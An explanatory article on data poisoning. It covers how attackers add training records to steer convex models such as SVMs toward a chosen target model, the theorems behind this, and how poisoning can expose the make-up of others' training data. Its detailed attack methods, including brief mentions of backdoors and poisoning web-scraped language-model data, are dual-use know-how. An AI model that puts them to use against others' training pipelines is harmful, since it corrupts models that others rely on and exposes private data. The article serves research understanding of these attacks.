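# Data poisoning that steers a model to a chosen target, and poisoning that reveals the make-up of training data

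## What can someone gain by adding records to another party's training set?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training records to change the resulting model. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, which developers often gather from customers, business partners or the open web. An outsider who can slip records into the collection therefore has some influence over the model. Most research on poisoning concerns damage, such as making a spam filter block legitimate mail, but researchers have also proved theorems about two other aims. An attacker may want training to produce a particular model chosen in advance, or may want the finished model to reveal a fact about everybody else's records, such as the share of women among them.

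### How training turns records into a model

Take a filter that sorts email. Each record is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers describing a message (how often each word occurs, say) and $y$ is its label, $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A linear model has one weight per word. The weights together form a vector of parameters, $\theta$, and the model classifies a message as spam when the score $\theta^\top x$ is positive. A loss function, written $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, puts a number on how badly the model does on a single record. For the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, that number depends on the margin $m = y\,\theta^\top x$, which is positive when the model classifies the record correctly. The formula, known as the hinge loss, is

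$$\max(0,\; 1 - m)$$

A spam message with a score of 2 has a loss of 0. A score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7, because the model classifies the message correctly but by too small a margin, and a score of $-1$ gives a loss of 2.

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set $D$, plus a penalty on large weights. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write it like this:

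$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \;\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta; x, y) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$$

Minimising the average loss is called empirical risk minimisation. The "risk" is the expected loss over the whole population, and the average over the available records is an estimate of it. The second term, the regularisation term, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the model less likely to fit a few odd records at the expense of the overall pattern.

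The hinge loss is convex, which means that for any two parameter vectors, the loss at a point between them is never higher than the straight line joining their two losses. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat floor, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest level. Models could still tie on the flat floor, but the squared penalty rules this out. If two different models tied for best, the model halfway between them would have an average loss no higher than the mean of theirs and a penalty strictly below the mean of theirs, so it would beat both. There is therefore exactly one best model. Deep neural networks lack this guarantee, and two training runs on the same records can produce different models.

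For an attacker, a single best model means that the records determine the outcome. Anyone who has the records and knows the loss and $\lambda$ can compute the model that the victim will get, and can work out beforehand how one more record would change it. If poisoned records make up a share $p$ of the whole training set, the quantity that training minimises becomes

$$(1-p)\,\times\,\text{average loss on clean data} \;+\; p\,\times\,\text{average loss on poisoned records} \;+\; \text{penalty}$$

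and the attacker writes the middle term. Some papers give the poisoning ratio instead, which is poisoned records divided by clean ones. Ten poisoned records beside ninety clean ones make a share of 10% and a ratio of about 11%.

### Where untrusted records come from

Spam filtering is the standard example. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a popular filter, in an organisation that periodically retrains it on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker only needs to send mail, which the victim correctly labels as spam and uses in the next round of training. In one version of the attack, each message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words, so ordinary words acquired high spam scores and legitimate mail started to look like spam. With 101 attack messages alongside 10,000 others, about 1% of the training set, most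 users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on.

That percentage makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. The US standards agency NIST (2025) records several large real-world campaigns, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Google's Gmail filter.

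Training sets scraped from the web have the same weakness. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that someone with a few Reddit accounts could have added text to that collection.

An untrusted contributor may also have been invited to take part. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, imagine a group of small companies that pool their email to train a joint spam filter. Cryptographic methods can keep each company's mail hidden from the others during training, but they cannot practically guarantee that the mail a company submits is genuine. One company could submit doctored mail to learn something about its competitors.

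### Aiming at a goal, or aiming at a model

Most poisoning attacks are objective-driven. The attacker expresses a goal as a quantity and searches for records that maximize it. Indiscriminate attacks, which NIST files under "availability", aim to reduce overall accuracy, as the dictionary attack did. Others target a single known input. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the victim's spam folder. When the attacker was well informed, their attack kept the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, such as a small patch on an image, appears in the input.

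Jagielski and colleagues study an attacker who wants errors on one subgroup of the population, a broader target than a single input, and normal behaviour everywhere else. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, adding 126 records raised the error on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy outside it stayed close to that of a model trained without them. The attacker never saw the victim's training data and designed the attack using a separate sample from the same source.

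Directly optimizing poisoned records for a goal is computationally demanding. The records affect test error only through the parameters that training produces, which Koh and colleagues observe take a lot of computation to find. Strictly speaking, every candidate set of records requires another training run. The usual shortcut is to adjust the records a little at a time in whatever direction advances the goal, but these searches often end at mediocre solutions. A new goal also tends to require a new attack.

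A model-targeted attack has two steps. The attacker first picks a target model, a specific parameter vector that already has the desired fault, and then looks for records that will bring the induced model (the one that training actually produces) close to it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, argue for separating these steps. Choosing a target involves only parameters, so the attacker can measure a candidate's error on the subgroup in question and keep or discard it without considering poisoned records. The method for finding records that lead to the target then doesn't depend on why the attacker chose it. Suya and colleagues used the same procedure for quite different purposes. On US census data, their target models put every member of a chosen low-income cluster in the high-income class, and on images of handwritten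 digits, their target models were meant to have overall error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%.

The second step also has a natural measure of progress, the distance between the induced model and the target. This makes it possible to prove that the induced model converges to the target as the attacker adds records.

Splitting the problem this way doesn't make it easy to choose a target, though. An attacker who ignores the records when choosing may pick a target that takes a huge number of them to reach, or one that no permitted records can produce. Suya and colleagues largely leave the choice of a good target to later work and use a rule of thumb from Koh and colleagues, who look for parameters with high error on test data but low error on the training data.

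### One person's record and everybody's records

The other attack comes from privacy research, where the best-known question is about individuals. In membership inference, an attacker who has a particular record tries to find out whether the victim trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example. If a hospital trains a dosage model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set can reveal that they have the disease.

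The attack works because models often respond differently to records they trained on than to new ones. To learn what the difference looks like, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the victim's model and are built on similar data whose make-up the attacker knows. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' responses to records they trained on from their responses to other records, and uses it to predict whether a given record was in the victim's training set. On hospital discharge data from Texas, the classifier was over 70% accurate.

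In property inference, also called distribution inference, an attacker tries to learn how common a yes-or-no trait is among the records in a training set. Chase and colleagues describe a company that trains a spam filter on its internal email and shares the filter. The company expects the filter to reveal which words tend to indicate spam, and may not mind. But the filter can also reveal how much of the company's email is negative in tone, and a rise in negative emails near the end of a financial quarter could mean that results will disappoint. The attacker can choose this trait even though nobody labelled the emails by tone, because the words of an email also convey its tone.

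In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) turn a version of this story into a game. A coin flip decides whether the training emails come from a population in which 80% are negative or one in which 50% are. The trainer draws a sample and trains a model, and the attacker inspects the model and guesses which population it was. The attacker's advantage is the gap between how often they guess "80%" when it is true and how often they guess it when it is false. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect guessing gives 1.

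Whether this counts as an attack is debatable, since a model is supposed to capture the statistics of its data. Suri and Evans acknowledge that such an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary statistical learning. The most workable test is probably whether the owner meant to disclose the information. A company that shares a spam filter, for example, doesn't intend to reveal its employees' morale. Standard privacy guarantees don't settle the question, because they limit what a model reveals about any single record, and here no single record matters much.

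The idea goes back to *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013), which trained a classifier on other classifiers to infer properties of their training data, such as the accents of the speakers used to train a speech recogniser. It assumed full access to the finished model and no tampering with its training. *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) extended the approach to deep neural networks, again using the model's internal weights. Chase and colleagues then studied an attacker who contributes records before training and afterwards sees only the labels that the model predicts, not its weights.

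### What the two attackers know and control

The model-targeted attacker and the poisoning attacker in property inference start from very different positions.

| | Model-targeted attack (Suya and colleagues) | Property inference with poisoning (Chase and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Sees all of it | Sees none of it, but can draw similar records with and without the property |
| Training method | Knows it in full, including the loss and the regularisation | Knows the training algorithm and the features |
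| Access to the trained model | Needs none | Label-only access: sends queries and sees the predicted labels |
| Records | Adds records with any features and any labels; alters and removes none | Adds a share $p$ of the training set; alters and removes none |

The row on clean data matters most. Suya and colleagues assume full knowledge of that data to study the worst case, though they acknowledge this may be unrealistic. Chase and colleagues assume less, and their assumptions are easier to accept when companies pool their data, since each company is entitled to know how the others will process its data.

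Both attackers choose their records by predicting how adding them will change the best model. In the model-targeted attack, the best model is the one that minimises the regularised loss, and the attacker can find it by running the victim's training procedure. The property-inference attacker has no clean data to train on, so they reason about the most accurate classifier possible for the mixture of clean and poisoned records, and about which of its predictions would differ between a training set where the trait is rare and one where it is common. The theorem supporting the model-targeted attack requires a convex loss, suitable regularisation and an attainable target, meaning a model that training would produce on some set of permitted records. The theorem supporting property inference requires a training method that comes close to the best possible accuracy, and enough records with the trait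 whose correct label is uncertain.

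## How can added records lead training to a chosen model?

Researchers were using poisoned data to steer training toward chosen models several years before anyone proved that the approach had to work. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, took the idea from machine teaching, the study of which examples a teacher should show a student who learns in a known way. An attacker who knows how the victim trains can work backwards from the chosen model to the poisoned examples, just as the teacher can work backwards from the lesson.

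### Two earlier methods

Mei and Zhu wrote the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the victim fits parameters $\hat\theta(D)$ to a training set $D$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat\theta(D)-\theta^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \text{effort}(D, D_0)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the target model, $D_0$ is the original data, and the effort term grows with the size of the changes. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that solves all of them is very unlikely to exist.

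A convex loss allows a shortcut. At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero, so the attacker can replace "$\hat\theta$ is the best model for $D$" with the equation "the gradient of the training loss at $\hat\theta$ is zero". This is the simplest form of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions for short. The equation also shows how the model responds to a small change in the data. If a feature changes slightly, the slope at the old parameters is no longer quite zero, and the parameters have to shift to restore it. Writing $f(D,\theta)$ for the gradient, the shift is

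$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}$$

The attacker uses this formula to work out which small changes bring the model closer to the target, makes them, retrains and repeats.

Mei and Zhu tried the method on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for high or low quality. Their hypothetical attacker wanted a support vector machine to judge quality by alcohol alone. They relabelled every wine by its alcohol content, trained a second model on those labels and used its weights as the target. The attack then altered the original wines' measurements until training gave the same weights. Its effort score was 370, compared with 515 for a simple baseline that changed each wine's measurements just enough to fit the target model.

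The changes an attacker makes depend heavily on how the attacker measures effort. In another experiment, Mei and Zhu took 101 yearly counts of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which show a decline of about 0.1 days a year, and looked for the smallest changes that would hide the trend. Penalising the squared changes led to small adjustments in every year, while penalising the absolute changes led to a single large adjustment, to the last year.

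All these attacks edit existing records, which usually requires access to the victim's database. They are also not guaranteed in general to reach the target, because they search by small steps and can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Mei and Zhu report a proof that their support vector machine problem is convex, which rules this out in that setting but not in others. The search also works on a table with a fixed number of rows, so an attacker who wanted to add records this way would have to decide how many before starting.

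Koh and colleagues took the target as given and built their whole attack on the zero-slope condition. Suppose there are $N$ clean records and $T$ poisoned ones. With a convex loss and a squared penalty, training produces $\theta^*$ exactly when

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla\ell(\theta^*;x,y)\;+\;\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\nabla\ell(\theta^*;\tilde x,\tilde y)\;+\;(N+T)\,\lambda\,\theta^* = 0$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. (The hinge loss has a kink where the gradient isn't unique, but a similar condition holds.) An attacker who knows the clean data can calculate the first sum, and the poisoned records have to cancel it together with the penalty term. The search involves no retraining, which makes it fast. On a set of Enron emails, this KKT attack took 27 seconds to raise the test error to 17%, while an attack that followed gradients through the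 training process took 286 minutes.

To illustrate the condition, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on a record $x$ is half the squared error, $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$. Training without a penalty then returns the mean of the data. Suppose also that there are 100 clean records with mean 0, permitted values run from $-1$ to 1, and the target is 0.5. The gradient for each record is $\theta - x$, so the clean gradients at the target add up to 50. If all $T$ poisoned records have the same value $x$, their gradients add up to $T(0.5-x)$, and the total is zero when $x = 0.5 + 50/T$.

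With $T=100$, the attacker adds a hundred 1s. With $T=200$, adding two hundred copies of 0.75 produces the same model. With $T=50$, the formula gives 1.5, which isn't a permitted value, so the condition has no solution. The attacker gets closest by adding fifty 1s, which leaves the model at 0.33.

Koh and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs few distinct poisoned records. For a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, if some set of $T$ poisoned records produces the target, then copies of two distinct records, one per class, can also produce it, with no more than $T$ copies in total. For the hinge loss, a record that the target classifies correctly with a margin above 1 has a gradient of zero and can be left out. Any other record contributes $-\tilde y\tilde x$ to the gradient, so $n$ records labelled as spam contribute the same as $n$ copies of their average.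 If the permitted set is convex, the average is itself a permitted record. The target's score on it is still no more than 1, so each copy contributes its full gradient. Records with a margin of exactly 1 can contribute a fraction of theirs, so the theorem allows fractional copies, which a real attacker has to round. With $k$ classes, the same approach gives at most $k(k-1)$ distinct records.

This result makes the search much smaller, but it assumes that a working set of records exists, so it doesn't tell the attacker whether $T$ records are enough. The KKT attack minimises the length of the vector on the left of the zero-slope equation, and Koh and colleagues don't prove how quickly the remaining length shrinks as $T$ grows. The attacker has to start the search again for each $T$. With the hinge loss, the search is convex once the attacker fixes how many poisoned records go in each class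 (Koh and colleagues tried seven splits), but with the logistic loss it isn't.

### Adding one record at a time

Suya and colleagues gave up on solving for the whole poisoned set at once. Their algorithm starts from the clean data and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and all the poisoned records so far.
2. Among all permitted records, find the one on which the loss of $\theta_t$ exceeds the target's loss by the most.
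3. Add that record to the poisoned set.

The attacker runs this loop privately. The victim receives the finished set and trains once.

The comparison with the target in step 2 is essential because a record that the current model fits badly might be one that the target fits badly too. Adding such a record would change the model, but not necessarily move it toward the target. Subtracting the target's loss singles out records that the target fits well and the current model fits badly. When training reduces the loss on one of these records, the model becomes more like the target there.

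The attacker can stop adding records after reaching a budget, a desired error rate or a chosen distance from the target model. If the attacker stops early, the records found so far still form a usable attack. Retraining at every step takes the most time. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, adding two copies of each record roughly halved the running time and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

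The quantity that step 2 maximises also serves as the measure of progress. Suya and colleagues define the loss-based distance from a model $\theta_1$ to a model $\theta_2$ as

$$D(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{(x,y)}\;\big[\ell(\theta_1;x,y)-\ell(\theta_2;x,y)\big]$$

where the maximum runs over all permitted records. If the distance is 0.1, no permitted record exists on which $\theta_1$ has a loss more than 0.1 above that of $\theta_2$.

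In the single-number example, the clean model is 0 and the target is 0.5. The permitted record that most favours the target is 1, so the algorithm adds a 1. As long as the model is below 0.5, this remains the best choice. After $T$ steps the model is $T/(100+T)$, and its distance from the target is

$$D(\theta,\,0.5) = \tfrac12(1-\theta)^2-\tfrac12(1-0.5)^2$$

| 1s added | Model | Loss-based distance to the target |
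|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the attacker continued and pushed the model slightly above 0.5, the record that most favoured the target would then be $-1$, and the next step would bring the model back down.

The loss-based distance isn't a distance in the usual sense, because it depends on the direction. From 0.2 to 0.5 it is 0.195, but from 0.5 to 0.2 it is 0.405, since the record that matters is then $-1$. A small loss-based distance doesn't by itself guarantee similar parameters, but Suya and colleagues prove that it does for the hinge loss. If the absolute weights of each model add up to at most $r$, and the first model is within $\epsilon$ of the second, then their weights differ by at most $r\epsilon$ in total. The proof uses a record labeled $-1$ whose features are all $+1/r$ or $-1/r$, with signs matching the differences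 between the weights. Neither model has a score below $-1$ on this record, so the hinge loss is on its sloping part for both, and the gap between their losses is the total weight difference divided by $r$. The proof requires only that the attacker be allowed to use such a record.

### Why the distance has to shrink

The convergence theorem, Theorem 1 in the paper, concerns the first $T$ models that the algorithm trains. At least one of them has a loss-based distance to the target of no more than

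$$\epsilon=\frac{\alpha(T)\;+\;L(\theta^*)-L(\theta_c)\;+\;N\lambda\,\big(R(\theta^*)-R(\theta_c)\big)}{\gamma\,T}$$

In this formula, $\theta_c$ is the clean model, trained on the clean data alone, and $L$ is a model's total loss on the $N$ clean records. $R(\theta)$ is the penalty before it is multiplied by its strength $\lambda$, so for the squared penalty $R(\theta)=\frac12\|\theta\|_2^2$. The constant $\gamma$ is at most 1 and depends on the target and the training set-up, but not on $T$. $\alpha(T)$ is an upper bound on regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning. The paper's main text leaves the penalty term out of the numerator, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

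As the attacker adds records, only $\alpha(T)$ can change in the numerator, so the bound goes to zero if $\alpha(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$.

In each round of online learning, the learner commits to a model, then sees a record and incurs a loss on it. The regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed comparison model on the same records. Shalev-Shwartz (2012) explains in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* that if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap to the best fixed model shrinks to zero. The theory makes no assumption about where the records come from, and an adversary may choose each one after seeing the learner's current model.

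Suya and colleagues treat their attack as online learning. Round zero is the whole clean data set, and each later round is one poisoned record. The learner uses the "follow the leader" rule, which always picks the model with the lowest total loss on everything seen so far. This is equivalent to retraining on the clean data plus the poisoned records. To account for regularisation, each poisoned round also includes one copy of the penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$, and round zero includes $N$ copies.

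Now compare the learner with the target model. In each poisoned round, the attacker picks the record with the largest loss gap, so the learner's excess loss on that record is the loss-based distance $D(\theta_t,\theta^*)$. If the total regret is at most $\alpha(T)$, then

$$\underbrace{L(\theta_c)-L(\theta^*)+N\lambda\big(R(\theta_c)-R(\theta^*)\big)}_{\text{round zero}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[D(\theta_t,\theta^*)+\lambda\big(R(\theta_t)-R(\theta^*)\big)\Big]\le\alpha(T)$$

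Moving the round-zero terms to the right side gives the numerator of $\epsilon$. Without the penalties inside the sum, the proof would end here. The $T$ distances would add up to at most the numerator, so their average would be at most the numerator divided by $T$, and the smallest distance can't exceed the average.

The constant $\gamma$ accounts for those penalties. If $\theta_t$ has smaller weights than the target, its lower penalty offsets part of the distance, but not all of it, because the target is attainable. On the training set that produces the target, the target has the lowest sum of average loss and penalty, so a model with a smaller penalty must have a higher average loss, and the increase in loss must exceed the reduction in penalty. At least one record must show a loss gap as large as the average, so the distance also exceeds the reduction in penalty. For every such model,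 at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance remains after subtracting that reduction.

It remains to bound the regret. A learner who could retrain on each record just before facing it would have no regret at all, so regret comes only from being one record behind. One record among $N+t$ can't change the model much. The squared penalty makes the training objective curve upwards everywhere, and the best model then moves by an amount of order $1/(N+t)$. The loss on the new record changes by a similar amount. Adding up these changes, and dropping $N$ to keep the formula simple, gives a sum of the form $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T$, which is at most $1+\log T$. The precise bound, which Suya and colleagues adapt from McMahan's *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014), is

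$$\alpha(T)\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{2\lambda}\,(1+\log T)$$

for the squared penalty, where $G$ is the steepest slope that the regularised loss on a single record can have as the parameters change. Dividing by $T$ gives a distance of order $\log T/T$.

A regret bound normally serves as a guarantee for a learner facing an adversary, but here it helps the attacker. A learner that does nearly as well as every fixed model must do nearly as well as the target model, even on the records where the two differ most.

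The single-number example provides a check on the bound. Half the squared error already curves upwards, so no penalty is needed, $\gamma$ is 1, and 1 replaces $\lambda$ in the regret bound. The target's total loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's by $100\times\frac12\times0.5^2=12.5$. The slope never exceeds 1, so $\alpha(100)\le\frac12(1+\log 100)\approx2.8$. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least one of the first hundred models is within about 0.15 of the target. Their actual distances average about 0.13, so the bound on the average is fairly tight. But it can be very loose for the best model, which here is the hundredth, trained with ninety-nine added 1s and only about 0.001 from the target.

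In the abstract of the 2020 preprint, the distance is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned records. For 10,000 records and ignoring constants, that would be 0.01, compared with 0.0009 for $\log T/T$. The slower rate may come from the appendix, which sets out to show that regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$ before proving the logarithmic bound. Regret of that order would be enough for convergence, and dividing it by $T$ gives $1/\sqrt T$. The abstract's rate is still a correct upper bound, because $\log T/T$ shrinks faster, but the theorem gives a tighter one. Suya and colleagues left the sentence with the slower rate out of the abstract when they published the paper in 2021.

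### What the guarantee requires

The target must be attainable. In the single-number example, no set of numbers between $-1$ and 1 has a mean of 1.5. If the attacker aims for 1.5 anyway, the algorithm adds 1s until the model reaches 0.5. At that point the model and the target are equally far from 1, and the model is closer to every other permitted value, so the loss-based distance is zero. An attacker who used that distance as a stopping rule would stop with the model one unit away from the target.

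For a target at the very edge of the attainable range, there may be no positive $\gamma$, although the appendix treats $\gamma$ as positive for every attainable target. With a squared penalty added to the single-number example, training returns the mean divided by $1+\lambda$, so the largest attainable model is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which requires every record to be 1. A model just below this target has a higher loss on the record 1, but its lower penalty offsets nearly all of the difference. The fraction that remains shrinks to zero as the model gets closer to the target, so no positive $\gamma$ works for every model and the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm still approaches the target, but the theorem doesn't prove it. For a support vector machine whose features can take a wide enough range of values, Suya and colleagues calculate that $\gamma$ is at least $1-\lambda\|\theta^*\|_2^2$,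 so the guarantee is weaker when the target has large weights or the victim regularises heavily.

Without convexity, an adversary who sees the learner's choice can force high regret. Shalev-Shwartz describes a learner who must answer yes or no in each round, while an adversary always makes the opposite answer correct. The learner is wrong all $T$ times, but either always answering yes or always answering no would have been wrong at most half the time. The regret is therefore at least $T/2$, so the average regret per round never falls below $1/2$. The theorem doesn't cover deep neural networks because their losses aren't convex.

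A convex loss alone isn't enough either. Suppose the model is a number between $-1$ and 1 and the losses are straight lines. Follow the leader can then jump from one end of the range to the other whenever a small change reverses the slope of the total loss, and an adversary can make each jump a mistake. The hinge loss is made of straight pieces, so the support vector machine needs the squared penalty to prevent these jumps. If the loss itself curves upwards strongly enough, as the squared error does, any convex penalty is enough. The theorem's rate also requires the slope $G$ to be finite. For the hinge loss, $G$ depends on the size of the features, so there must be a limit on how large the features of a permitted record can be.

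The algorithm assumes that the attacker has all the clean data, which is the assumption least likely to hold in practice. At every step, it retrains on this data and uses the result to choose which record to add. An attacker with only a similar sample could run the same algorithm, but the theorem would then apply to the model trained on that sample and guarantee nothing about the victim's model.

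Finally, step 2 has to search every permitted combination of features and labels for the record with the largest gap. This search is manageable for the hinge loss, because each model's loss on a record is either zero or a linear function of the features. The difference between two losses therefore consists of a few linear pieces, and standard solvers can find the maximum on each one. The difference between two logistic losses isn't made of linear pieces and can have many local peaks, so Suya and colleagues search for a high one using gradient methods from several random starting points. They note that a similar guarantee holds if the gap they find is always at least some fixed fraction of the largest one. The attacker generally can't check this condition without knowing the largest gap.

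### Choosing the target

The numerator of the bound includes the target's extra loss on the clean data, compared with the clean model, because the poisoned records have to outweigh the evidence in the clean data. In the single-number example, a target of 0.5 raises this loss by 12.5 and takes 100 added records, while a target of 0.25 raises it by about 3.1 and takes about 33. If several models would serve the attacker's purpose, the one with the lowest loss on clean data is usually the best choice.

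Koh and colleagues had already built their method for choosing targets around low clean loss. It starts with test records that the clean model fits badly, reverses their labels, and adds several copies of each to the clean data. The model that training produces from this mixture becomes a candidate target. The reversed labels raise its error on the test set, but its clean loss should stay fairly low. Since the candidate is the best model for the mixture, its total on the mixture, counting both loss and penalty, is no higher than the clean model's. It follows that

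$$\text{extra cost on clean data}\;\le\;\text{clean model's cost on the relabelled copies}$$

The right-hand side tends to be small because the clean model disagreed with the original labels and so tends to agree with the reversed ones. The left-hand side is the fixed part of the numerator in Theorem 1, although Koh and colleagues devised the method before the theorem existed.

Training can also reach a target made this way if the relabelled records are permitted, because training with them produced the target. The relabelled copies are already an attack, and a model-targeted method is meant to get close to the same model with fewer records. Koh and colleagues generated many candidate targets by varying the number of copies and the threshold for a bad fit, which gave 99 models for the Enron emails. They discarded any model that had both lower test error and higher training loss than another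 candidate, which left 48. They then ran the attack on each remaining target and kept the most damaging result.

Suya and colleagues improved the procedure by updating the model that identifies badly fitted records as they went along, instead of always using the clean model. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, their new target with roughly 10% error had a clean loss of 3,233, down from 4,941, and the number of poisoned records needed to get within 0.1 of the target fell from 5,810 to 2,432. For the target with roughly 15% error, the clean loss fell by only about 14%, but the number of records fell by more than half. Lower clean loss seems to make a target easier to reach, but the second comparison suggests that other factors matter too.

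Suya and colleagues found that attackers could often reach the error rate they wanted with fewer records by choosing a target model with a higher error rate and low clean loss. In the single-number example, aiming too high requires no extra records, because an attacker who wants 0.5 but aims for 0.9 adds the same 1s and still reaches 0.5 after a hundred records. When the goal is to misclassify an entire subgroup, no target can have an error above 100%, so Suya and colleagues instead chose targets with an especially high loss on that subgroup. Koh and colleagues similarly noticed that, with the KKT attack, falling short of an ambitious but unattainable target sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one exactly.

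## How many added records does a chosen model take?

Theorem 1 guarantees that the attack gets close to an attainable target if the attacker adds enough records, but a better attack might need fewer. Suya and colleagues proved a second theorem that gives a lower bound on the number of records any attack must add to produce the target.

### Comparing the target with a rival

Training returns the model with the lowest total cost, counting loss and penalty over all the records, so the target has to beat every other model. Take any one of these rivals, $\theta$. On the clean data alone the rival may have a lower total cost than the target, and the poisoned records have to make up the difference. Each of them can make up only so much, because no permitted record favours the target over the rival by more than the loss-based distance $D(\theta,\theta^*)$, adjusted for the difference in penalties.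 Dividing the rival's lead by the most that one record can take off it gives the bound:

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta^*)-L(\theta)+N\lambda\,\big(R(\theta^*)-R(\theta)\big)}{D(\theta,\theta^*)+\lambda\,\big(R(\theta)-R(\theta^*)\big)}$$

As before, $L$ is the total loss on the $N$ clean records and $\lambda R$ is the penalty. With fewer than this many poisoned records, the rival still has a lower training objective than the target, so training can't end at the target. It might not end at the rival either, since a third model could have a lower objective than both.

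The inequality holds for every rival, and Theorem 2 takes the largest value that any rival gives. The proof assumes only that training finds the model with the lowest total loss, and it doesn't use convexity. That assumption is safe for a support vector machine but not for a neural network.

The single-number example has 100 clean records with mean 0, permitted values from $-1$ to 1, and a target of 0.5. The clean model, 0, is the obvious first rival to the target. Its total loss on the clean data is 12.5 lower than the target's, and the most helpful permitted record, a 1, reduces this gap by 0.375. The bound is $12.5/0.375\approx 33.3$, so the attacker needs at least 34 records.

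A rival closer to the target gives a better bound. The model 0.4 has a lead of only 4.5, but a 1 now takes off just 0.055, and the bound rises to 81.8. For any rival $\theta$ below the target, the formula simplifies to

$$T\;\ge\;100\times\frac{0.5+\theta}{1.5-\theta}$$

which tends to 100 as the rival approaches 0.5.

The attack trains a good rival model at every step, so an attacker doesn't have to search for one. To choose the next record, the attack also computes the loss-based distance from that model to the target, so calculating the bound takes hardly any extra work.

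| 1s added so far | Intermediate model | Lower bound it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 71.4 |
| 99 | 0.497 | 99.5 |

The last row shows that the attack uses as few added records as possible in this example. The bound is 99.5 and records can only be added whole, so at least 100 are needed, which is exactly how many the attack uses.

This agreement extends beyond the example whenever the loss is convex and the permitted records form a closed and bounded set. The largest value over all rivals then equals the true minimum, apart from rounding to whole records. Comparing the target with rivals very close to it tests whether the poisoned records can cancel the pull of the clean data in each direction. If $T$ records are enough for each direction separately, then by convex duality some mixture of records works for all directions at once. In practice, nobody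 can try every rival, and a bound computed from only a few may be too low.

### The range of permitted records

All of these numbers depend on values being limited to the range from $-1$ to 1. Without that limit, a single record of 50.5 is enough, because it moves the mean of the 101 records to 0.5. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because there is then also no limit on how much one record can favour the target, so the denominator is infinite and the bound falls to zero.

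Between these extremes, if permitted values run from $-u$ to $u$, the attacker needs $50/(u-0.5)$ records, rounded up. That is 100 for $u=1$, 34 for $u=2$ and 6 for $u=10$. The clean data and the target are the same in each case, so the number of records needed depends on the limits on what a record may contain. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes benefited from weak limits of this kind, since its messages could be very long.

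### Records used in the experiments

Suya and colleagues tested their attack on three data sets:

- **Adult** is the US census data, with 15,682 training records and 57 features after processing. The task is to predict whether someone has a high income. The researchers grouped people into 20 clusters and took the low-income members of each cluster as a subgroup. They attacked the three subgroups on which the clean model was most accurate (100% in each case), using target models that misclassify the whole subgroup.
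- **MNIST 1–7** has 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s, each with 784 pixels.
- **Dogfish** has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. A pretrained neural network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and the victim trains a linear model on these. The target models were meant to have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The victim trained either a linear support vector machine or logistic regression, a linear model with the smooth loss $\log(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x})$. The attack stopped once the induced model was within a set loss-based distance of the target. For the support vector machines, these results compare the number of records with the lower bound:

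| Data and goal | Records added | Lower bound | Added, as a ratio to clean data | Bound, as a ratio to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first subgroup | 1,866 | 1,667 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Adult, second subgroup | 2,097 | 1,831 | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Adult, third subgroup | 2,163 | 1,863 | 13.8% | 11.9% |
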